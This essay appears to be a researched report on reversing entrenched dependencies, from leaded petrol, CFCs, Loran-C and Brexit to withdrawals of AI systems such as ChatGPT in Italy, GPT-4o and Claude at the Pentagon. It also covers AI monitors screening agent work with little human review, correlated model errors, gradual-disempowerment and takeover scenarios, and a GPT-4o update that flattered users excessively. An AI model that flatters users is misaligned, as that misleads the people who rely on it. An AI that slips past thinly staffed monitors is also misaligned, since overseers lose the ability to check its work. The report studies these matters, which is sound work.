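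CFCs stay in the air for decades, and some for about a century. The United Nations' 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. American scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. If the projection is right, full recovery will come 92 years after the first warning, and it will not reverse the skin cancers people developed in the meantime.

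### Loran-C and the missing backup

Navigation is a less encouraging case, because the United States closed a working fallback, Loran, and has not managed to replace it. The Allies developed Loran during the Second World War. A receiver worked out its position from the differences in arrival time between radio signals from at least three ground stations. By the height of the Cold War, Loran covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

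GPS, the American satellite system, was far more precise than Loran and became fully operational in 1995. Phone networks, stock exchanges and power grids came to depend on it for exact time as well as position. But its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. A Transportation Department study warned about this in 2001. Loran's signals are much stronger, and the two systems are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

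In 2006 the government asked a panel chaired by Bradford Parkinson, the chief architect of GPS, whether to keep Loran. In *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty et al., 2009), the panel unanimously recommended finishing an upgrade called eLoran and running it for twenty years. The upgrade was about 70% complete and had cost $159 million. Finishing it would cost another $143 million, slightly less than the $146 million needed to decommission the old network, so the panel described eLoran as effectively free.

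That comparison leaves out the cost of running it, which the panel listed separately: $20 million a year after staff cuts, and $289 million for overdue repairs. Over twenty years, keeping Loran would have cost 143 + (20 × 20) + 289 = $832 million. Closing it therefore saved up to about $690 million, or $34 million a year. (The panel called its estimates a worst case.)

The British government estimates that one day without satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion (roughly $1.8 billion). At $34 million a year, a backup would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of that size about every fifty years, and an outage would probably cost the United States more because its economy is several times larger. But the backup would protect only people with suitable receivers. The panel warned that companies would not make these receivers, and users would not buy them, until the government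 committed to the system.

The government announced on 8 February 2008 that eLoran would be the national backup. Fifteen months later, President Obama declared Loran-C, the version then in service, obsolete. Maritime Reporter (2015) gives the official savings as $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) objected that the larger figure ignored the cost of closing and demolishing stations and cleaning up the sites. The panel estimated that these costs would have reduced the savings to $44 million.

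Congress allowed the closure only if the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need Loran as a backup. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard terminates LORAN-C signal* (2010) records that the broadcasts stopped at 3 p.m. on 8 February 2010, exactly two years after the government had promised to keep the system. That October, Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed a backup, according to the official history in *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*.

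Rebuilding would have been affordable. Martin Faga, a former head of the agency that runs America's spy satellites, told the House Transportation Committee (2015) that the country could build eLoran and run it for twenty years for several hundred million dollars. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. The US Department of Transportation's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021) came out a month after that deadline and states that it is "not an implementation plan". The department had tested eleven technologies, but suppliers told it that no single one would suit every user. It also found no clear sign that phone companies would pay for a backup.

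RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for a GPS backup, said in about 2021 that Congress had not funded the law and that neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had asked it to. The Biden administration had proposed repealing it. RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) was still calling for a national system this December. It quotes a defence official who in October mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases but did not say whether civilians could use it.

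Leaving this arrangement would cost little by the standards of the American budget, yet the country has remained dependent for sixteen years. Part of the reason, as Parkinson and colleagues had pointed out, is that many agencies would benefit from a backup but none had reason to take responsibility for it. The government saved money as soon as it closed Loran, but to rebuild it, one department would have to pay now to protect everyone else from something that might never happen.

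Britain has got further, though its first attempt failed. Its lighthouse authorities offered eLoran to ships near seven ports in 2014, but gave up at the end of 2015 because France and Norway were closing their stations. Britain's remaining transmitter could supply the time but could not fix a position by itself. In November 2025, the UK government announced £71 million to begin a national system (*Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had planned a first service by the start of 2028 and a complete one by 2030, but warned that these dates were not firm (*eLoran Programme*, 2025). An extract from the government's 2026 space strategy in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) confirms the £71 million and adds £248 million for a national timing centre. China, Russia, South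 Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems running throughout.

Some navigation skills have also needed rebuilding. Parkinson and colleagues reported that navigators' traditional skills had begun to fade because GPS gave them fewer chances to practise. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015.

### Powers handed to Europe

Governments can lose control of powers that they delegate to another institution. National governments wrote the European treaties and meant to stay in charge, but the political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *The Path to European Integration* (1996) that gaps opened in their control for four reasons. Politicians cared more about the next election than about powers their successors might miss. They could not foresee how policies would interact. New governments inherited commitments that they would not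 have made. And the European Commission and the Court of Justice used their powers in ways that governments had not expected.

In 1986 Britain agreed that a majority of European Community member states could set rules on health and safety at work. In 1993 the other members used that power to limit the working week to 48 hours. The British government considered the limit a matter of employment policy, challenged it in court and lost.

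Pierson gave three reasons why a government could not easily close such gaps. The European institutions would resist. Changing a treaty required every member's agreement, so any country that liked the existing rule could block the change. Firms and public bodies had also adapted to European rules, which made leaving more disruptive. Governments kept the right to leave, but Pierson thought the growing disruption had made this almost unthinkable.

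In June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48%. Britain had joined in 1973 and left on 31 January 2020, though most of the old rules applied for another eleven months. People still disagree about whether membership was a harm that needed correcting, so there is no agreed date when the harm was recognized. But the case still tests whether a country can take back powers after 47 years of membership.

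Pierson was right that leaving would be expensive. Britain agreed to pay the EU roughly £30 billion to settle its commitments, and government departments had spent at least £4.4 billion on preparations by the time it left. At the peak, 22,000 officials were working on them. The government's independent forecaster assumes that the new trading arrangements will reduce productivity by 4% in the long run. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom and colleagues, 2025) estimates a larger loss, of 6% to 8% of output by 2025. Both estimates depend on guesses about how Britain would have done inside the EU.

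The European Commission had negotiated Britain's trade deals since 1973, so the country had few people who knew how to negotiate them. The government's trade policy team had about 45 staff in mid-2016 and several hundred within three years. The government hired its chief negotiation adviser from New Zealand. At first the team mostly copied the EU's existing agreements with other countries, which gave it time to learn. Britain's first entirely new deal, with Australia, came five and a half years after the Brexit referendum. A former minister who had been involved later told Parliament that Britain had given away too much.

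Regulators had a harder time. In 2022 the National Audit Office found that bodies taking over work from the EU were short of specialists such as toxicologists and vets. The agency responsible for chemicals had also lost access to the EU's safety data. Companies would have to submit much of that data again, at great expense, and the government has repeatedly postponed the deadlines.

Parliament had copied most EU law into British law so that it would not lapse when Britain left the EU. In 2022 ministers proposed to let almost all of it expire by the end of 2023, but they later cut the list from several thousand laws to about 600. They also planned to replace the EU's safety mark with a British one, but in 2023 decided to keep accepting the EU's mark indefinitely for most goods, because manufacturers wanted to sell the same product in both markets. Britain had regained the right to set its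 own rules, but often found that using it was too expensive.

Britain's departure from the EU is itself hard to reverse. The EU's medicines agency moved from London to Amsterdam, and if Britain rejoined, it would probably not regain its budget rebate and exemptions.

Pierson was wrong to think that the high price of leaving the European Union would rule it out. Many British voters did not believe the forecasts of economic loss, and others thought self-government was worth the money. How strongly exit costs deter people therefore depends partly on what they expect and value. But leaving was also easier for Britain because it had its own currency. In 2015 Greek voters rejected their lenders' terms by 61% to 39%, but their government accepted similar ones within days, because refusing could have meant leaving the euro while Greek banks were shut.

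### What the reversals had in common

These cases took very different amounts of time:

| | From adoption to warning | From warning to exit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1 year | 72 years in the United States, 97 worldwide |
| CFCs | About 44 years | 22 years in rich countries, 36 worldwide |
| American reliance on GPS without a national backup | 6 years | 25 years so far |
| British membership of the EU | No agreed date | Under 4 years from the vote |

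How long the United States took to abandon leaded petrol depends on which warning you count from. Counting from Patterson's 1965 paper, it took 31 years. Still, recognising a mistake early did not necessarily lead people to correct it soon afterwards.

Five conditions recur in the reversals that succeeded:

1. People had a substitute that kept the service going. Drivers could still drive and refrigerators still worked, just as British homes still had electricity after coal. Britain used copied laws and trade deals in the same way.
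2. Someone could make all the competitors move together. The EPA regulated every American refinery, and the Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out.
3. Some powerful companies stood to gain, or at least to lose little. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol, and Du Pont could sell the new chemicals.
4. The evidence came from people who did not depend on the product, such as Patterson and the British Antarctic Survey.
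5. The exit came in stages, with more time or money for those who found it hardest.

Brexit met the third and fourth conditions poorly, since most large firms opposed it and the evidence remained in dispute, but a referendum gave the government a mandate that made up for this. Loran failed mainly on the second condition, because no agency had both the duty and the money to act for everyone.

The first condition also limits how much these cases can prove. Replacing lead or CFCs changed one ingredient and let people live much as before. Nobody had to give up driving, which would have been a far better test of whether a society can reverse a dependence it has built its towns around.

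A further problem with drawing lessons from reversals is that people remember the arrangements that ended. Asbestos met several of the same conditions. Doctors have known for about a century that it damages the lungs, manufacturers have substitutes for most of its uses, and dozens of countries have banned it. Yet mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year. To estimate the odds of a reversal, a researcher would need a list of every entrenched arrangement that people came to regard as harmful, including the ones they still live with. Nobody has such a list, and even a complete one would omit the harms that people never noticed. The five conditions are therefore better understood as making a reversal easier than as guaranteeing one.

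### Does resistance break the ratchet?

Opponents of the existing arrangement had a part in each of these reversals. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios of gradual catastrophe leave such people out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that these scenarios include positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, but no negative feedback, such as protest or regulation, which would slow the process. He is criticizing Kulveit and colleagues' thesis of gradual disempowerment and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

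Jedlička expects AI to create opposing political camps, in which people whose incomes depend on it would defend it and those who had lost work or independence would organise against it. Many of these opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and welfare systems differ, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may resist before the technology arrives, early enough to prevent the takeover. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

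Jedlička is right that people do not usually watch passively. The local votes against data centres in 2026 are a recent example. Differences between countries matter too, because a country that keeps its old skills or equipment can show others that the alternative works, as those that kept Loran have done. But his criticism of Kulveit and colleagues goes a little too far, because they do consider resistance but expect AI companies' wealth to weaken it. The disagreement is about whether resistance or that wealth would be stronger, and Jedlička doesn't try to measure either.

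Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 but failed to stop their use. He also cites the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose work he cites, however, judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Steam-powered threshing still became common within a few decades.

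Resistance can also build so slowly that reversal is expensive by the time half of voters want it. Suppose that 20% of voters want the benefits office to drop its software in the first year, and that the share grows by five percentage points a year. Opposition would grow steadily, as Jedlička expects, and reach half of voters after six years. If the exit cost started at £1 million and rose by £5 million a year, it would by then be £31 million, 31 times the original cost.

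Jedlička calls the outcome of such conflicts indeterminate, warns against survivorship bias, and accepts that a defeated revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. Leaded petrol illustrates the last point. Its opponents got it off the market in 1925, little more than two years after its launch, when few engines needed it. After the committee cleared it in 1926, the industry could cite an official verdict whenever anyone objected again, and nearly half a century passed before the American government began to remove the lead.

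## Attempts to withdraw AI from use

Governments, employers and AI companies have taken AI systems away from people who were using them, but an organisation can give up an AI system without giving the work back to people. If the benefits office dropped its software, it could buy a rival company's, go back to an older version, or hire caseworkers, and only hiring caseworkers would reduce how much it delegates.

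### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, four months after OpenAI released it. OpenAI responded to the concerns, and Italians got the service back on 28 April.

Many programmers work publicly on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those in countries that still had ChatGPT. For example, if activity fell from 100 to 90 in Italy during the block and from 100 to 96 elsewhere, Italian activity would be 90/96 of what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 6%.

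Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers who listed an employer were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, but then recovered. Other measures of their output did not change significantly. The researchers suspected that people had lost time looking for ways around the block, because Italians' use of tools for bypassing censorship rose sharply.

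*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, did not find the same result. It covers more than 36,000 users over four working days before the block and four after it. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' work, except that they resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Programmers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days after the block, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them code whose faults they could not recognise. That explanation is plausible for the models of early 2023 but much less so for today's.

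Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole block. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week, so the longer period does not explain why the two papers disagree. The estimated weekly fall then shrinks to under 1% before growing again to about 7%, so it is hard to tell whether programmers were adapting.

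The papers also differ on which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had yet launched in the European Union. But programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

The block therefore reduced programmers' output by between almost nothing and about 6% for a month. Nearly all of them had learned to program without ChatGPT, and no employer had reorganised around a product that was four months old. The benefits office was in much the same position in its first year, when the manager could cancel the subscription with little disruption.

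### Outages and four days without AI

ChatGPT outages also provide some evidence about the effects of losing access to AI. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, describes a study of eight outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Share trading fell by roughly 10%, but only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. The fall was larger among professional investors. A separate analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* by He, found that small investors traded 5.6% less during outages.

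These effects are surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old. But an investor who expects ChatGPT to return within hours can wait, so an outage doesn't show how investors would cope if they lost it for good.

The same problem affects a small experiment in South Korea. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI tools to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and all but one were under 27. The participants underestimated how long tasks would take, accepted lower standards in their writing, and put some work off until the study ended. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Participants also felt more ownership of the work they did without AI.

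One student told the researchers that she would not have taken part during a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Unlike most of the Italian programmers, she had no earlier skill to return to. Oh and colleagues attribute many of the difficulties to people having arranged their work around instant help, rather than to lost skill. Either problem would make a longer withdrawal harder, but an employer could allow more time for a task much sooner than it could teach someone to program.

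### Companies that hired people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of an employer that changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that a customer service assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in the assistant's first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a person.

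Klarna's return to human agents began as only a small pilot, though many headlines treated it as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before it decided to add people. It had therefore added some people while delegating more work to AI. These are the company's own figures, and it had a reason to impress investors, since it sold shares to the public in September 2025. Finding people was fairly easy because Klarna had mostly used agents from outsourcing companies, which could supply more.

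In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the staff keep them.

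The bank's admission is better evidence than Klarna's figures because it was embarrassing and came after a union had challenged the bank's account. The reversal was also easy because it came within about a month, when the employees were still available. If the union had waited two years, it would have had to ask for new recruits, and fewer people would have remained to report that calls were still coming in. The bank reversed the job cuts but did not announce that it would stop using the bot.

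It is hard to say how common such reversals are. In a 2025 survey for Orgvue, 55% of business leaders who had made staff redundant because of AI said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits when employers worry about such mistakes, and a leader can regret a redundancy without hiring anyone back. Visier, another workforce software company, examined employment records from 142 companies in 2025 and found that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. That figure covers layoffs for every reason and leaves out companies that hired someone else, perhaps in a country with lower wages. The press also gives less coverage to employers that quietly keep using AI than to those that apologise.

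### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024, and some users became attached to its warm, talkative manner. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested that they had lost a friend or a writing partner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite petitions and further protests, ending a six-month reprieve. Business and education customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until April. OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. The share also understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and offered GPT-4o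 only to paying users.

Users could not keep GPT-4o running themselves because OpenAI had never released its weights. They got it back only because OpenAI had kept a working copy and was willing to pay for the computers to run it. An organisation that plans to return to an older model if a new one goes wrong depends on its supplier in the same way, unless the older model is open-weight and the organisation can download and keep a copy.

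A change to an AI system can be reversed quickly while the supplier cooperates. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and it began restoring the previous version three days later, when users had had little time to build anything around the update. OpenAI did not hand any work back to people, either then or when it later withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users moved from one AI model to another, and those who most disliked the withdrawal wanted to keep using AI.

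### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The American government's dispute with Anthropic led to a much larger withdrawal. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it, and allowed six months to switch to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September, according to the court's opinion as reported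 in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Claude had become important to the military within two years of November 2024, when Anthropic and the software company Palantir first offered it to defence agencies. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the military had used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and a defence official expected removing it to be a "huge pain in the ass". Claude was also part of Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence.

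A substitute for Anthropic's AI was available almost at once. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and that it soon added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

The courts reached different conclusions about different parts of the order. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the wider campaign, including the orders to other agencies and to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply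 chain risk*). In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago". He also claimed that troops preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

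The removal finished about a month late. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, and the delay occurred because Claude was built into several systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). A Russian-language account, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), adds that former military personnel and contractors told the BBC that Claude was still being actively used to analyse data the week before. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven, unless the analysis took place in another system.

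Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said later in October that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar and Michael both had an interest in saying the move went well. But even if it went less smoothly than they claim, the Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded system in just over seven months while continuing to operate.

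The military was encouraging people to delegate more to AI while it removed the model it had relied on most. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

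Maven had lost a supplier before. Google worked on the project in its early years, when Maven used AI to analyse drone footage, but let its contract end in 2019 after employees protested. Other companies took over the work.

### The cost of changing supplier and the cost of giving up AI

Michael told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. An organisation that can use several models is in a much stronger position if one company raises its prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. AI models are easier to replace than many older kinds of software because most can follow the same instructions in ordinary language. An organisation that switches still has to test the new model, connect it to its data and get security approval.

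Changing supplier would cost the benefits office far less than giving up AI. Suppose moving to a rival's software would cost £1 million, returning the work to caseworkers would cost £30 million, and the faulty system does £2 million of harm a year. If the rival's software doesn't make the same error, the move pays for itself in six months. If it makes half as many wrongful refusals, the move pays for itself in a year. But if every supplier's software makes the same error, changing supplier achieves nothing, and the office is left with the option of returning the work to caseworkers for £30 million.

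Competition between suppliers protects customers better against a bad supplier than against a fault that all AI systems share. It also doesn't help if people decide that no machine should do a certain task, such as judging appeals.

Some companies may try to escape their software suppliers by having AI write programs for them. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that such a company would own its code but still depend on an outside AI supplier to write and maintain it. Leaving a software supplier this way could therefore make the company more dependent on AI. Software sellers can also use AI to tailor their products more closely to each customer, which makes leaving harder. Klotz reasons from economic theory and has no data on how often companies or sellers do these things.

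The cases differ mainly in who or what did the work afterwards:

| Case | How long people had used the AI | How long withdrawal took | What did the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 months | Immediate, for four weeks | Programmers, with other tools and ways round the block |
| Klarna | About 15 months | Never fully withdrawn | More AI, with some added staff |
| Commonwealth Bank | Newly introduced | About a month to reverse the job cuts | The same 45 staff, alongside the bot |
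| GPT-4o | 15 months at first removal | Immediate, then reversed for six months | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude in the Pentagon | Under 2 years | Just over 7 months | Models from other companies |

None of the five cases involved an organisation permanently taking back work that AI had done by itself for years. Italy came closest to returning work to people, but only for four weeks and with many exceptions. The bank's staff kept jobs that the bot had never fully taken over.

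These arrangements were also all recent. Most of the people who had done the work before were still employed or easy to hire, and few laws or budgets yet depended on AI doing it. By contrast, Rinta-Kahila's accountants, who had lost skills, had relied on their software for more than a decade. ChatGPT had been available for four years at the end of November 2026, so nobody has yet depended on it for as long as the imaginary benefits office had depended on its software when the auditor arrived.

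## How AI differs from the historical cases

In several of the historical cases, such as leaded petrol and CFCs, the people who noticed the harm did not depend on the product that caused it. AI could make such outsiders rarer, because auditors, researchers and journalists are adopting it at the same time as the organisations they watch. But unlike petrol engines or taxi medallions, AI can also help people leave a system.

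### When the people who check also use AI

Earlier automation usually changed one kind of work at a time. Autopilots took over most of the flying, but accident investigators still worked out for themselves why planes crashed.

At the benefits office, an auditor eventually found the wrongful refusals, and a charity or a university researcher might have found them sooner. But if all three use AI to choose which files to check, and their systems also treat a claimant's good week as evidence of good health, none of them will check the wrongful refusals. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions that depend on shared models may fail at the same time.

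Buying AI from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

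Suppose the office's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and the auditor's system misses one error in ten. If the two systems err independently, 100 wrongful refusals go unnoticed. If the auditor's system shares the flaws that caused half of the refusals, it misses those 500 cases and a tenth of the rest, or 550 in all.

AI companies already use AI to check AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week and pass about 50 of the most serious to people. No human team could read everything the agents do, so the alternative would probably be less checking. But people see only about one in 2,000 flagged records, and they depend on the monitors to choose which ones.

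AI can also help outsiders find harm. A charity with two employees could not read 10,000 refusal letters, but with AI it could sort them by diagnosis in an afternoon and find that people with multiple sclerosis were refused unusually often. The spread of AI makes checks less independent, but it also lets people check much more. The gain is largest for errors that someone has already thought to look for.

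Uneven adoption is the better answer to the worry about breadth, because it leaves some people working without AI, whose results others can compare with their own. The American figures below come from Census Bureau surveys, as reported in Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The others come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) and News.at's *Österreichs Unternehmen bei KI-Nutzung im EU-Spitzenfeld* (2026).

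| Businesses | Share using AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 24.6% | Autumn 2026 |
| United States, 250 or more staff | 40.7% | Autumn 2026 |
| United States, 5 to 9 staff | 21.1% | Autumn 2026 |
| Finland, all surveyed | 55% | Spring 2026 |
| Finland, publishing and ICT services | 96% | Spring 2026 |
| Austria, 10 or more staff | 30% | 2025 |
| European Union | About 20% | 2025 |

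The surveys ask different questions, so comparisons between countries are rough. The gap between large and small firms is more reliable. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found this gap in every European country studied.

A firm that doesn't use AI is useful as a fallback only if it does the same kind of work. A Finnish bakery that has never used AI can't decide disability claims, and in Finnish publishing hardly any firms without AI are left to compare with.

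Most firms have reorganised very little, which is stronger evidence that they could still withdraw. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of American businesses surveyed last winter said AI had not changed how many people they employed over six months, while 2.0% said it had reduced the number. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Most organisations therefore still employ the people who could take the work back, although headcounts can't show whether those people are losing their skills.

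### Using AI to leave an AI system

Software costs almost nothing to copy. An office that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the old version beside the new one, give both the same claims and compare the answers. The office can also go back to the old version if the surrounding rules and systems haven't changed.

AI could also make it much faster to repair old mistakes. Suppose the benefits office has to reopen 40,000 refusals and each takes an hour to review. Eight caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours a year, would need just over three years. If a different AI system flagged 4,000 suspicious files, they could review those in under four months. They could then check a random sample of 400 unflagged files. If eight of those (2%) were wrong, they could estimate that the system had missed about 720 wrongful refusals among the 36,000 unflagged files.

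Many organisations keep old software because nobody remembers what it does. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley said it had built an AI tool that translates old code into plain English instructions for rewriting it. The tool had processed nine million lines that year and saved 280,000 hours, about a year's full-time work for 150 people. These are the bank's own figures, but the saving is plausible, and missing documentation often accounts for much of the cost of replacing old software.

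AI might also help teach lost skills. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the school students in Bastani's experiment gained nothing measurable from a guided tutor. The benefits office would face a harder problem, because a tutor trained on seven years of its decisions would teach new caseworkers to refuse people whose illness comes and goes. Someone who knows the work would have to check the tutor's answers before new caseworkers used it.

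This kind of help can reduce dependence or move it elsewhere, depending on what the organisation needs afterwards. A caseworker who has learned to decide claims can do so during an outage. A written description of an old program stays readable even if the AI supplier goes bankrupt. But if the office has AI write a replacement program that only AI can maintain, it has exchanged one dependence for another, as Klotz argues about companies that build their own software. That may still be worthwhile if the new supplier is easier to leave. Britain made a similar exchange when it replaced coal with gas.

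Help from AI is also least reliable when the reason for leaving is a fault that many AI systems share. Expecting a cheap exit also encourages people to delegate more. In the option value example, the office did better to automate fully when leaving cost less than about £13 million. A manager who expects AI to cut that cost from £30 million to £10 million would therefore let the caseworkers go, and the office would have no fallback if AI helped less than expected.

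### How fast delegation is moving

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual correction assumes that AI will take decades to spread. The evidence against that assumption comes mostly from AI companies. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The share had been above 80% in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

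Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories and had Claude study how staff and AI did each kind. A separate copy of Claude then rated the degree of automation. 凤凰网 reports that no category reached full autonomy.

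Having Claude rate its own share of the work is a weakness, but outside evaluators broadly agree that the change is large. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from August to October and judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

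In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute more than 4,500. Reading that much at 400 lines an hour would take more than eleven hours, so engineers can't examine all of it closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the bottleneck. If Anthropic stopped delegating coding to AI, it could survive on less new code, but its engineers would still have to maintain a great deal of code that none of them had written, including some that none had read.

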